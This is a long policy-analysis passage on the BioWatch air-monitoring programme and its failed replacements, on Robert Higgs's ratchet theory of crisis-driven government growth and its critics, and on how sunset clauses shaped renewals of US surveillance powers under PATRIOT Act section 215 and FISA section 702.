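Each collector is a vacuum pump that draws air through a filter. A worker removes the filter by hand every day and takes it to a public health laboratory, where staff test it for five germs or groups of germs using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to identify. If the first test for any of them is positive, staff run several more on other parts of its DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and a local committee of health officials and emergency services decides what to do.

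Sampling takes up to 24 hours, collecting and delivering the filter up to four, and the laboratory work up to eight. A germ may therefore go unidentified for 12 to 36 hours, depending on when in the cycle it reaches the filter. A germ that arrives at a random time spends an average of 12 hours on the filter, and a faster laboratory can't shorten that. Changing the filters twice a day would halve that average but double the site visits and the laboratory work.

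Experts disagree about whether a warning after 36 hours is still useful. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* (2026), an invitation to apply for funding, cites a 2012 analysis that found many people exposed to anthrax would take up to two days to become critically ill. On that figure, the slowest alarm would come half a day before many victims became critically ill. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an independent panel, thinks patients arriving at hospitals would probably raise the alarm before BioWatch did, according to HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges*. Patients would feel ill before they became critically ill, but few doctors have seen a case of anthrax, so they might not recognise the first ones.

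### Alarms without attacks

From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 actionable results, about one a month. None was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. GAO explains that some of the germs BioWatch tests for live naturally in many parts of the United States. PCR can show that a germ's DNA is on an air filter, but not whether somebody released it.

A local committee would find it hard to act quickly on a BioWatch alarm because the alarm is so unlikely to mean an attack. If an attack happened once a century and BioWatch always detected it, roughly one alarm in 1,200 would mean an attack, given about 12 other alarms a year. Few officials would evacuate a city or hand out antibiotics on those odds without further checks, which would take more time. A large release would probably set off several collectors at once, which would be much more convincing, but a smaller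 one might not.

### The third generation

DHS knew from the start that BioWatch was slow. In 2003, the year the programme began, the department started work on a replacement that would collect air samples, test them and send the results electronically, all in one device. The replacement became known as Generation 3, or Gen-3, and the existing system as Gen-2. Gen-3 was meant to produce a result in under six hours and save the cost of daily collections.

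In 2008 DHS invited companies to compete for contracts, and two of the five that responded won them. Testing ran from May 2010 to June 2011, but one of the two machines failed to meet a requirement and dropped out. In a separate 2011 evaluation, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that DHS had deployed the original system without enough testing. They also questioned whether it could detect attacks and whether its positive results were reliable.

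In 2012 GAO advised DHS to reconsider whether it needed Gen-3 before buying it. DHS commissioned a comparison of the options and concluded that the advantages of an automated system did not justify the cost of switching. It cancelled Gen-3 on 24 April 2014 in a memorandum that also made Gen-2 the official programme. Defense Daily's *Despite Canceling Next-Generation Bio-Detection System, DHS Examining Upgrades, Advances To BioWatch* reports that officials called the threat real and said the department remained committed to the existing system.

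That comparison could justify rejecting Gen-3 but not keeping Gen-2. Suppose Gen-2 costs $80 million a year and saves $20 million, while Gen-3 would cost $130 million and save $50 million. Upgrading would cost $50 million more and save only $30 million more, so DHS would be right to reject it. But Gen-2 would still be losing $60 million a year, which a comparison of the two systems would not show.

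### What GAO found in 2015

After the cancellation, DHS officials told GAO auditors that Gen-2 could detect catastrophic attacks, which they defined as those causing 10,000 casualties. GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable information to support this claim.

DHS had commissioned four main tests of the equipment but had never set performance requirements to compare the results with. Even if a test shows that a collector usually detects a cloud of a certain density, DHS still needs to know whether the cloud from a 10,000-casualty attack would reach a collector and how dense it would be there. That depends on the wind, the place of release and the distance between collectors. DHS had computer models of such attacks, but they weren't designed to use the test results. Because DHS can't release live anthrax in a city, it tested with sealed chambers and harmless substitutes, and neither fully reproduces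 the dust, smoke and sunlight outdoors.

GAO recommended that DHS not upgrade Gen-2 until it had set requirements, measured the system against them and accounted for the uncertainties. DHS agreed and sponsored workshops and assessments by national laboratories, but GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. The recommendation concerned only upgrades, so DHS could keep running Gen-2 without completing this work.

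### The later replacements

DHS tried twice more.

| Programme | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 | Test air automatically, with results in under six hours | DHS cancelled it in 2014 |
| Biodetection Technology Enhancements | Improve the existing system | DHS ended it in 2018 as neither technically feasible nor affordable |
| Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21) | Combine air sensors with software that spots unusual readings | DHS postponed decisions on it in 2021 and later put it on hold |

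DHS ended the 2018 programme after testing all its components together with substitute germs. This was better practice than in 2003, when it deployed the older system first and tested it later. Ending the programme also kept that system in service, though DHS had not tested it to the same standard before deploying it.

BD21's sensors would monitor the air for biological material, and software would flag readings unusual enough to worry about. GAO's *Biodefense*, published in May 2021, warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals in the same range as a dangerous germ. DHS hoped the software would filter out these false alarms, but nobody had used such software to detect germs in a city, and DHS had not yet chosen the technologies. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department's under secretary for management later paused the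 programme until DHS had assessed what it needed.

The Bipartisan Commission wanted DHS to move much faster. It said BioWatch cost $80 million a year and had never consistently shown that it worked in the field. The Commission had previously recommended shutting it down unless reliable technology could replace it, but Congress hoped for a replacement without a gap. The Commission's new plan would give DHS 90 days to choose new equipment, 180 days to buy at least three technologies and 18 months to remove the old system.

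To show what was at stake, the Commission described an imaginary anthrax attack on the 2026 World Cup in which the stadium detectors report nothing and 46,257 people die. The scenario illustrates how bad an undetected attack could be, but does not show how many of those deaths a better detector would prevent. The timetable was also optimistic, since DHS had already spent years on Gen-3 without producing a machine it was willing to buy.

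### Closing the office

BioWatch has now been housed in at least four offices. DHS's science directorate ran it until 2007, followed by the Office of Health Affairs and then CWMD. The department and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had an earlier plan to close CWMD. Talking Points Memo's *A Bit of Hesitation* attributed that plan to a quirk in the office's legislative history rather than to its performance. The administration's budget requests for fiscal 2026 and 2027 both proposed eliminating CWMD and spreading its programmes across the department.

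Congress broke up the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) office in the fiscal 2026 appropriations act, which became law on 30 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where the parts went. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received the largest share, about $217 million, including $84 million for a "Biological Support Program" that is almost certainly BioWatch. Customs and Border Protection took over the large radiation detectors, and the science directorate took the research. A coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led CWMD, and Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expects this to reduce the influence of the office's work within the department.

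BioWatch now belongs to a directorate in FEMA's Office of Resilience, according to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026). It still runs more than 600 collectors in over 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states, covering about a third of the population, and workers still collect the filters every day.

Two funding offers in 2026 continued BioWatch without expanding it. In April CWMD offered up to $10 million in stopgap funding to collect filters from May through July in 17 named areas, including Los Angeles, Houston and Philadelphia. Congress abolished CWMD on 30 April, the day before the agreements were due to start. In July FEMA offered $35 million for up to 40 agreements, which could run until July 2031, with a first budget covering one year.

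BioWatch cost nearly $87 million in fiscal 2015 and has $84 million for 2026, so its overall budget has barely changed in cash terms but has fallen after inflation. The administration's request for fiscal 2027, released before the act passed, proposed moving CWMD's operational programmes, presumably including BioWatch, to CISA rather than FEMA. The administration therefore planned to keep the programmes even though it wanted to close CWMD.

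### The threat assessment did not fall

BioWatch does not meet the first condition for a ratchet, because its evaluators did not find that the threat had shrunk, although they doubted that the programme worked. In its April funding notice, DHS called a bioterrorist attack "a constant threat". The Commission cited American assessments that states and terrorist groups were pursuing biological weapons, and it wanted a better detector because it took the threat seriously.

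These assessments are not very informative, however. In 2008 the National Academies criticised how DHS estimated the probability of an attack in its bioterrorism risk assessment. The last full edition that GAO could find in 2015 was from 2010, and it had not fixed every problem. In their 2011 evaluation, the Academies noted considerable uncertainty about the likelihood and size of an attack. In its notice, DHS supports its view with a count of 33 biological attacks worldwide from 1970 to 2019, 21 of them in the United States. That averages less than one a year, and the count covers biological attacks in general, while BioWatch can detect only airborne releases of a few germs near its collectors.

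The notice also cites a 1997 economic study and updates its estimate to a loss of between $890 million and $48.8 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. The table applies the break-even formula used earlier for other security rules to these figures. It shows the minimum annual probability of attack that would justify spending $84 million a year on BioWatch, counting only attacks on 100,000 people in a place BioWatch covers, with a germ it looks for.

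| Loss from the attack | If the warning cut the loss by 10% | If the warning cut the loss by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $890 million | 94% | 31% |
| $48.8 billion | 1.7% | 0.6% |

If the attack exposed a million people, each percentage would be ten times smaller. BioWatch could therefore be well worth its cost or a waste of money, and nobody has the numbers to tell which. The size and probability of an attack are hard to estimate more precisely, but DHS could have learned more about how much the warning helps. GAO asked for part of that information in 2015.

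The measures in FEMA's current notice include the percentage of time collectors are running, the share of filters that workers collect and the share of samples they deliver on time. These are reasonable ways to check a local agency that collects filters, but an agency could score 100% on all of them even if BioWatch would miss an attack.

### Why BioWatch is still running

BioWatch has persisted mainly because no substitute was accepted. Each time a replacement failed, DHS kept the existing system. Closing BioWatch without a successor was never the default, and Congress wanted to avoid a gap in detection. Another attempt at a replacement may be coming. FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) quotes Julie Brewer, a senior official in DHS's science directorate, on the need for better detection in "high threat spaces". The directorate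 has tested detectors in the New York subway and may expand the work to cities such as Austin, Miami and Seattle.

Local agencies also have a reason to defend the programme. If FEMA makes all 40 agreements in its July offer, they will average $875,000 each, and recipients do not have to contribute their own money. Taxpayers pay about 25 cents each, so they have little reason to organise against it. But there is little public evidence that cities lobbied to save BioWatch, and Congress could easily have kept it without them. The companies that wanted to sell DHS a replacement had more to gain from change than from the existing system, but they did not succeed.

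Fear of blame is a plausible explanation but harder to document, because officials rarely admit to it. DHS dropped two replacements and paused a third, which was fairly safe because no city relied on them yet, but switching off the system already in use would expose an official to the full blame asymmetry. Cutting a security programme can also bring criticism without an attack. HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* describes a Los Angeles Times report that DHS had quietly cut several programmes created after September 2001. The Democratic chairman and senior Republican of the House Homeland Security Committee then warned the department that abrupt changes could put national security at risk. DHS had already made those cuts, so the prospect of criticism doesn't always prevent them.

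In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians close agencies after visible failures. BioWatch is unlikely to fail visibly unless it misses an attack. Auditors can report that its capabilities are unknown, but such reports rarely make news.

BioWatch may be useful even if its detectors are poor. In an opinion piece in The Hill, a supporter of CWMD recalls Seattle officials saying that the BioWatch committees were the only place where the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly. The writer credits that group with detecting COVID-19 first in the United States, although BioWatch does not test for it. According to DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, the programme supported more than 1,300 events, trainings and exercises that year.

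Most of these benefits don't depend on the filters. Regular meetings and joint exercises would cost far less than $84 million a year, and DHS could hold them without collecting samples from 600 sites every day. The best reason to keep the collectors is still that they might give early warning of an attack, but after 23 years DHS has not shown how likely they are to do so.

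## How crises expand state power, and how much of it recedes

BioWatch is a small part of what the US government took on after the attacks of 2001. Higgs set out the best-known theory of such growth in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), arguing that the government expands in every great crisis and afterwards gives back only part of what it gained. He studied the depressions of the 1890s and 1930s and the two world wars, and wrote mostly about control of the economy rather than security rules.

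### The five stages

Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, quotes the passage that divides an episode into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at a steady rate.
2. When the crisis comes, it expands suddenly.
3. It stays at the new size while the crisis lasts.
4. It shrinks, but ends up larger than the old trend would have made it.
5. Normal growth resumes from the higher level.

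Suppose an index of government size starts at 100 and would grow 2% a year without a crisis, reaching 122 after ten years. A crisis pushes it to 180, and it falls back to 140 by the tenth year. By Higgs's standard, the 18 points above the trend are the part of the expansion that stayed. If the index had fallen to 115, the government would still be bigger than before the crisis, but Higgs would not count that as a ratchet because it would be below the trend.

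Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, added that the gap between the government's size and its old trend has to last. If the government at 140 then grows only 1% a year, the old 2% trend catches up after about 14 years, and the crisis will only have brought forward growth that would have happened anyway.

The index is supposed to measure how much the government controls, which Higgs distinguished from how much it spends. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages is doing an old job on a larger scale, whereas one that drafts them has acquired a new power. Higgs thought governments prefer the second method in a crisis because it hides the cost that a tax bill would show, since nobody adds up what draftees lose by serving for low pay.

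He used "ratchet" more loosely than the term is used for security rules. He asked whether government returned to its old path, but not whether the danger had passed or whether the new measures were worth keeping.

### Why the retreat is partial

Many scholars had already suggested that officials and their clients defend the agencies a crisis creates. Higgs accepted that this happens, but he did not think it could explain why judges came to read the Constitution differently or why most of the public went along. Higgs and Twight (1987), in *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights*, gave three further reasons. First, officials get better at running the controls. Second, critics who warned that controls would lead to tyranny lose credibility when people can still vote and worship as before. Third, some people build successful careers under the new system and come to like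 it. New laws, agencies and court rulings matter too, but Higgs and Twight thought the change in public attitudes mattered most.

After the First World War the United States government gave back a great deal, including the railroads, which it had taken over in December 1917. Taxes stayed higher than before the war, and the law that returned the railroads kept them under heavy regulation. In 1917 Congress had also given the president power over dealings in gold and foreign currency, which Woodrow Wilson used to restrict gold exports. That power remained in law through the 1920s, though it would not have shown up in the federal budget. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used the same law to close the country's banks, the first in a series of steps that took the United States off the gold standard.

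Court rulings can sit unused in the same way. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a law that raised railroad workers' pay to prevent a national strike. In 1934 the Court relied on that ruling in letting Minnesota give borrowers more time to pay their mortgages.

Rent control in New York is a longer-lived example. The federal government fixed rents during the Second World War, and in 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that landlords had no right to a court review before the controls took effect. New York State took over the controls in 1950, and they still cover some apartments whose tenants, or their families, moved in before July 1971. City Journal's *The Regulation That Wasn't* compares this with a plan to control shop rents in the city, which nearly passed just as a severe recession began. Rents collapsed, shops stood empty and people forgot about the plan. The magazine's publisher, the Manhattan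 Institute, favours free markets, but the comparison is a good one because both measures were for the same city and only the apartment controls became law before the shortage eased.

However, it is debatable whether the shortage of homes ever eased. New York's rent laws depend on a housing emergency, defined as fewer than 5% of rental homes being vacant, and the city's 2023 survey found that 1.4% were. Supporters can say the condition for keeping the rules is still met. Many economists would reply that rent control helps prolong the shortage by discouraging people from building homes and from moving out of them.

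After the First World War, courts considered whether the emergency used to justify rent control in Washington, D.C., was over. *Holmes on Emergencies* describes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that whether an emergency exists, and how long it lasts, are questions of fact, so a court can find that it has ended. In 1924 he wrote for the Supreme Court that, on the facts the Court already knew, Washington's law would no longer be valid. Courts rarely go that far in security cases, where the government holds most of the facts.

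### Testing the thesis

Higgs found that several common measures of the US government's size followed his five stages in the 20th century. In *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, the introduction to a symposium on Higgs in *The Independent Review*, Hall and Yonk (2025) note that the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. Steady growth without any crisis could produce the same figures, so a long rise by itself doesn't prove much. They also count 1.9 million federal employees in 1950 and 3 million in 2024, but the population more than doubled, so federal employment per person fell. State and local employment grew much faster than federal employment.

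A proper test of a crisis's effect on state power needs an estimate of what would have happened without the crisis. Researchers can extend the pre-crisis trend, compare countries that did and did not go through the crisis, or trace one power through the archives to see who revived it and why. Higgs preferred the last method, which can show how a power survived but not how many others disappeared.

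The symposium's four papers mostly follow him:

- Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall study American nuclear weapons, where fear of Nazi Germany and then of the Soviet Union compounded each other.
- Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm argue that the United States and China each treat the other's expansion as a crisis, which leaves both with less chance to retreat.
- Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March examine the federal programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, and find that the government kept funding production after the emergency ended.
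- Mikayla Novak's paper is theoretical, and looks at how people use moral arguments to entrench what they gained in a crisis.

The nuclear paper is the most useful test of the theory because the number of weapons went down. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to about 3,700 by 2023. The reduction began when the Soviet threat was still severe, and Coyne and Hall attribute it to changing ideology. The vaccine paper gives a less convincing example of a ratchet. The government still buys flu vaccines every year, but flu and COVID-19 both persist, so the programme's merits might explain why it continues.

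The best statistical evidence comes from *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015), which analysed all wars from 1965 to 2010 across many countries. It found that wars permanently expanded the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This supports Higgs's distinction between what a government controls and what it spends, and counts against citing total spending as evidence for his theory. The study measured economic regulation, however, so it doesn't show that security rules last.

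### The Swedish objection

The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. If Sweden's government could grow that large without severe crises, crises may not be the main cause of government growth anywhere. Cowen added that many Western governments were already growing before 1914 and grew quickly in the 1970s, after a decade of relative calm and prosperity.

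*Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (Cowen, 2021) gives a partly technological explanation for why ratchets appear stronger in the 20th century than before. Large organisations need good communications and coordination, which became available only in the late 19th century. Higgs explained the timing differently. He thought the ratchet needed a public that expected the government to act, and in America that expectation began with the Progressive Era around 1900. Cowen doubted that ideology could be the final explanation. Econlib (2012) quotes his argument that ideology partly reflects wider social conditions, so something else must have changed people's minds.

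Cowen had talked the economist Bryan Caplan out of the Higgs theory, but Caplan had second thoughts when he looked up the Swedish figures. In a 2014 Econlib post, he noted that the Second World War raised the government's share of the Swedish economy by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. Sweden stayed out of the fighting but spent heavily to arm itself, so it did have a crisis. Cowen replied in the comments that this made things worse for Higgs, since Swedish spending had returned to its long-run trend after the war. Caplan thought that the trend itself had become steeper in the 1930s and that only some of the wartime increase had gone away. Another reader pointed out that the answer depends on the starting point chosen for the trend line.

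Cowen's objection is strong against the claim that crises explain most of the growth of government, but Higgs had not quite claimed that. He wrote in 1985 that government would grow without crises too, and that he wasn't looking for a single cause. He also complained, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that economists kept treating his theory as being about spending, when the most important legacies were institutional and ideological. His example was the generation of ambitious Americans who served in wartime government and took its contacts and attitudes back to their law firms and universities.

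This correction is fair, but it weakens the theory in another way. If the most important effects don't appear in any statistics, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Higgs compared ideology to technological progress, which economists infer from the growth their other variables don't explain. He proposed checking the role of ideology against speeches, court opinions and private papers, which can work for a particular law but works less well for a whole century.

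### Is there a mechanism, and would it be bad?

Posner and Vermeule argued that the ratchet theory has no mechanism, mainly against civil libertarians, who feared that every emergency leaves the president with more constitutional power. They also doubted that voters and legislators would behave as the theory assumes, because people who knew from experience that emergency powers stay should grant fewer of them or attach conditions. Although Lawson calls himself a notorious libertarian, he agreed in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times* (2007) that the civil libertarians' claims of a persistent bias came with little evidence and no plausible mechanism.

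Higgs and Twight had proposed mechanisms 16 years earlier, but these mechanisms depend on changes in attitude that are hard to observe. A simpler mechanism needs no lasting change in attitudes, because a law stays in force until Congress and the president agree to change it.

Suppose police powers run from 0 to 100. Congress wants them at 40, the president wants them at 60, and the law sets them at 45. The law stays there because the president would veto a cut and Congress would not pass an increase. Then a terrorist attack raises both preferences by 25, to 65 and 85. Congress passes a bill setting the powers at 65, and the president signs it because he prefers 65 to 45. A few years later, both preferences return to their original levels. Congress wants 40 again, but the president is only 5 points from his ideal at 65 and would veto anything below 55, so Congress settles for 55.

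| What happens | Powers before | Powers at the peak or trough | Powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, followed by a permanent law | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| Attack, followed by a law that expires | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| Scandal over police abuses, followed by a permanent law | 45 | 25 | 40 |

The first row has the same shape as Higgs's diagram, even though everyone is rational and nobody has permanently changed their mind. If the law expires instead, the powers return to 45 and stay there, because Congress prefers 45 to anything higher.

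The third row supports Posner and Vermeule, who asked why people who believe in ratchets expect them to move only towards more state power. Here a scandal lowers both preferences by 25, and the police end up with less power than they started with. The best American example is probably the 1970s, when a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies and Congress restricted them. A reader of the blog Crooked Timber gave this example in 2010, along with the reactions against McCarthyism and against the mass arrests of suspected radicals in 1919 and 1920. In the post, the Australian economist John Quiggin noted that his government was moving to undo parts of its 2005 anti-terrorism law.

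The long-run direction of state power therefore depends on whether scares are larger and more frequent than scandals. Attacks are public, while abuses of secret powers often come to light years later or never. This suggests that scares outweigh scandals in security policy, but nobody has counted them. Posner and Vermeule did not believe in a ratchet towards liberty either, and thought individual rights had grown for other reasons.

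Posner and Vermeule also deny that a lasting change is necessarily bad. They credit the Civil War with the end of slavery, the Depression with Social Security, and the Second World War with bringing many more women into paid work. Higgs sees programmes like Social Security as part of the problem, since he cares most about private property and free markets. Measuring how far government receded will not settle that disagreement. The third condition for a ratchet is that the rule does not stay because of its merits, so a security rule kept because of what people learned from a crisis would not count as one. If the attack in the example had proved that the old powers were too weak, both preferences would have stayed higher afterwards, and 55 might be the better level.

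### Emergencies also strengthen opponents

*Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) questions whether crises give governments too much power. Because everyone wants a law quickly, a few legislators who threaten delay can extract concessions. The wish for national unity also pushes the government to compromise.

Three days after September 11, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible. The White House had also asked for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression and to spend whatever it judged necessary, but Congress refused both requests. Minutes before the vote, Senate leaders also rejected wording that would have allowed military force inside the United States. Within days, the administration also asked for power to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without court review. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT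 Act that October, allowing seven days' detention with court review, and House Republicans insisted on expiry dates for some of the act's surveillance powers. After the London bombings of July 2005, the British government asked Parliament to let the police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Parliament rejected the proposal and allowed 28 days instead.

Some of these requests were opening bids, as Vermeule admits, so the gap between what governments asked for and what they got overstates the opposition's success. Britain still doubled its previous 14-day limit. A larger problem is that Vermeule studied how powers begin, not whether they end, which is what the ratchet is about. Hinkle (2020), in *COVID and Leviathan*, complains that presidents were still using the 2001 authorisation nearly two decades later. Congress had kept it narrow but gave it no expiry date.

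The expiry dates in the 2001 legislation also bear on Posner and Vermeule's point about rationality. Some legislators foresaw that emergency powers might stay and used their bargaining power to prevent it. That counts against the idea that crises make everyone shortsighted, but it doesn't help explain laws that passed without expiry dates.

### From wartime government to a single rule

Higgs's thesis is about government as a whole, and individual agencies and powers may not follow the same pattern. Hinkle mentions New Deal agencies that remain long after the Depression, but three quarters of the New Deal agencies that Boin and colleagues tracked no longer existed by 2007. A government's budget can also return to trend while a particular search power stays in force.

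Changing ideology also does little to explain why one rule survives and another doesn't. The shoe rule ended while the liquids limit stayed, although the same passengers and politicians lived with both.

His point about hidden costs applies much better to individual rules. If a checkpoint rule delays 900 million passengers a year by 30 seconds each, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the rule costs the public $150 million a year. That sum appears in no budget, so no committee has to approve it again. If the government paid guards to achieve the same result, Congress would see the cost every year.

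This suggests that powers written into law, court precedent or an agency's charter should recede less easily than spending. The cases partly support this.

| Case | What receded | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold controls, 1917 | Wilson's restrictions on exports | The president's legal power, which Roosevelt used in 1933 |
| Internment of Japanese Americans, 1942 | The camps, soon after the war | A 1943 Supreme Court ruling that upheld a curfew on them, which the Court has never formally overruled |
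| Peacetime draft, 1948 | Conscription, in 1973 | The agency that registers young men |
| Chemical plant standards | The legal authority, in 2023 | Much of the staff and funding, for more than a year |
| BioWatch's parent office | The office, in 2026 | The detectors and their budget |

The first three cases fit the pattern because the practice or the spending ended but the law, precedent or agency remained. In the last two, the law or the office ended first and the funding continued longer. The chemical standards had an expiry date, and Congress closed BioWatch's parent office without deciding to stop the monitoring.

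The cases are too few, and too clearly chosen for their contrasts, to show how often each outcome occurs. Still, they suggest that whether a power recedes depends mostly on what happens if nobody acts. A permanent statute or a precedent stays in force unless someone changes it. Annual funding is supposed to need a fresh decision, but Congress often copies the previous year's figure, so it can be almost as durable.

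## Sunset clauses in US surveillance law after 2001

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it, so inaction ends the law instead of keeping it in force. After September 11, Congress put expiry dates on several new surveillance powers. The two most disputed are section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which covers records, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which covers the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress has renewed these two powers at 16 of their 18 deadlines, but section 215 expired in March 2020 and section 702 in June 2026.

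### How a deadline changes the politics

Suppose 40 of 100 senators want to end a power, 35 want to keep it, and 25 have no firm view and mainly want to avoid blame. A bill needs 51 votes to pass. If the power is permanent, a repeal bill gets only 40 votes and fails, because the 25 won't vote for it.

In a Senate where 35 members support an expiring surveillance power, 40 want it to end and 25 could vote either way, supporters need 16 more votes to renew it. When the 25 fear blame for an attack after a lapse, they vote to renew, and the power continues unchanged despite the deadline. After a scandal over misuse, they may also fear blame for renewing the power unchanged, so they can demand limits in return for their votes. If they and the supporters can't agree on the limits, the power expires, although only 40 senators wanted it to.

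A deadline can therefore weaken the blame asymmetry, but it can also strengthen it. Security officials issue warnings before a deadline, which they have no regular occasion to do for a permanent law, and each legislator's vote is on record. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on a community news site, reports that in November 2026 three senior officials wrote a letter saying that delay in restoring section 702 would endanger people at home and troops abroad. If an attack follows, anyone who opposed renewal will have to explain why they ignored that letter.

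Legislators who want to avoid both kinds of blame can pass a short extension. Congress did this at nine of the 18 deadlines, each time for less than four months.

Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, which makes a permanent surveillance power harder to repeal and an expiring one harder to renew.

### The deadlines

Section 215 expanded what the FBI could demand with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears intelligence applications in secret. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that it covered "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard the FBI had to meet. Two other powers were set to expire on the same dates. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who keeps changing phones. The other, the "lone wolf" amendment of 2004, covered foreign suspects with no known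 link to a terrorist group.

| Section 215 deadline | What Congress did | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended it to 3 February 2006 | None |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended it to 10 March 2006 | None |
| 10 March 2006 | Renewed it with limits to 31 December 2009 | None |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended it to 28 February 2010 | None |
| 28 February 2010 | Renewed it unchanged to 28 February 2011 | None |
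| 28 February 2011 | Extended it to 27 May 2011 | None |
| 27 May 2011 | Renewed it unchanged to 1 June 2015 | None |
| 1 June 2015 | Let it lapse, then renewed it with limits to 15 December 2019 | About two days |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended it to 15 March 2020 | None |
| 15 March 2020 | Let it lapse | Over six years so far |

Congress enacted section 702 in July 2008.

| Section 702 deadline | What Congress did | Gap |
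|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged to 31 December 2017 | None |
| 31 December 2017 | Extended it to 19 January 2018 | None |
| 19 January 2018 | Renewed it with limits to 31 December 2023 | None |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended it to 19 April 2024, in the annual defence bill | None |
| 19 April 2024 | Renewed it with limits to 20 April 2026 | A few hours |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended it briefly | None |
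| Later in April 2026 | Extended it to 12 June 2026 | None |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse | Nearly six months by early December 2026 |

### Phone records and the 2015 lapse

The 2006 renewal let recipients of section 215 orders challenge them in court and ordered audits by the Justice Department's inspector general. The same year, the National Security Agency (NSA) began using secret court orders under the section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Few members of Congress knew about the collection. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said, and the agency kept them for five years.

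Congress renewed the section unchanged in 2010 and 2011. Before the 2011 vote, the administration prepared a classified paper on the programme for members to read, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Many members therefore voted to renew a power without knowing its main use.

They found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders. In July the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment to cut off the programme's funding. Congress and the president also asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, to study the programme. The board's report of 23 January 2014 recommended ending it, with two of the five members dissenting (Free Government Information). The chairman presented the report to the House Judiciary Committee twelve days later (Medine,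 2014, *Statement of David Medine*).

The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Over seven years, it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Defenders replied that a search that finds nothing can still reassure investigators that a plot overseas has no American branch. That is a real benefit, but officials had claimed a larger one, that the programme stopped attacks.

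This finding concerns how much the programme reduced risk, which is one term in the break-even formula. If the reduction is close to zero, the programme isn't worth its cost however high the threat is. The board therefore did not need to show that terrorism had become less likely, and it did not claim this.

The programme continued after the report. In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the number needed to proceed. A year after the report, the board still listed its first recommendation as "not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015).

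The deadline of 1 June 2015 put pressure on supporters of the programme. A federal appeals court had ruled on 7 May that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, and the House then passed a new version of the reform bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88. Senate leaders wanted a clean renewal, or at least a short extension, but Senator Rand Paul objected to the extensions, and the section lapsed at midnight on 31 May. On 2 June the Senate passed the House bill by 67 votes to 32, and President Obama signed it that evening.

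The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 left phone records with the phone companies and required the NSA to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for those connected to a specific number or similar term. It also gave the agency six months to wind down bulk collection, so the programme continued after the law that had authorised it lapsed.

Reformers had lost narrowly in 2013 and 2014, but much the same proposal passed in 2015 because surveillance powers that its opponents wanted to keep would otherwise have expired. The appeals court's ruling also helped. Without the deadline, though, Senate leaders who opposed the bill could probably have kept it off the floor.

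### The power that nobody restored

In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had received under the replacement programme since 2015, because some companies had sent it data it had no authority to hold. By early 2019 it had decided that the programme was not worth running and had stopped using it. In August 2019 the director of national intelligence nevertheless asked Congress to make the programme's legal authority permanent, because the administration wanted to keep the power in case it became useful later.

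In February 2020 the oversight board reported that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have.

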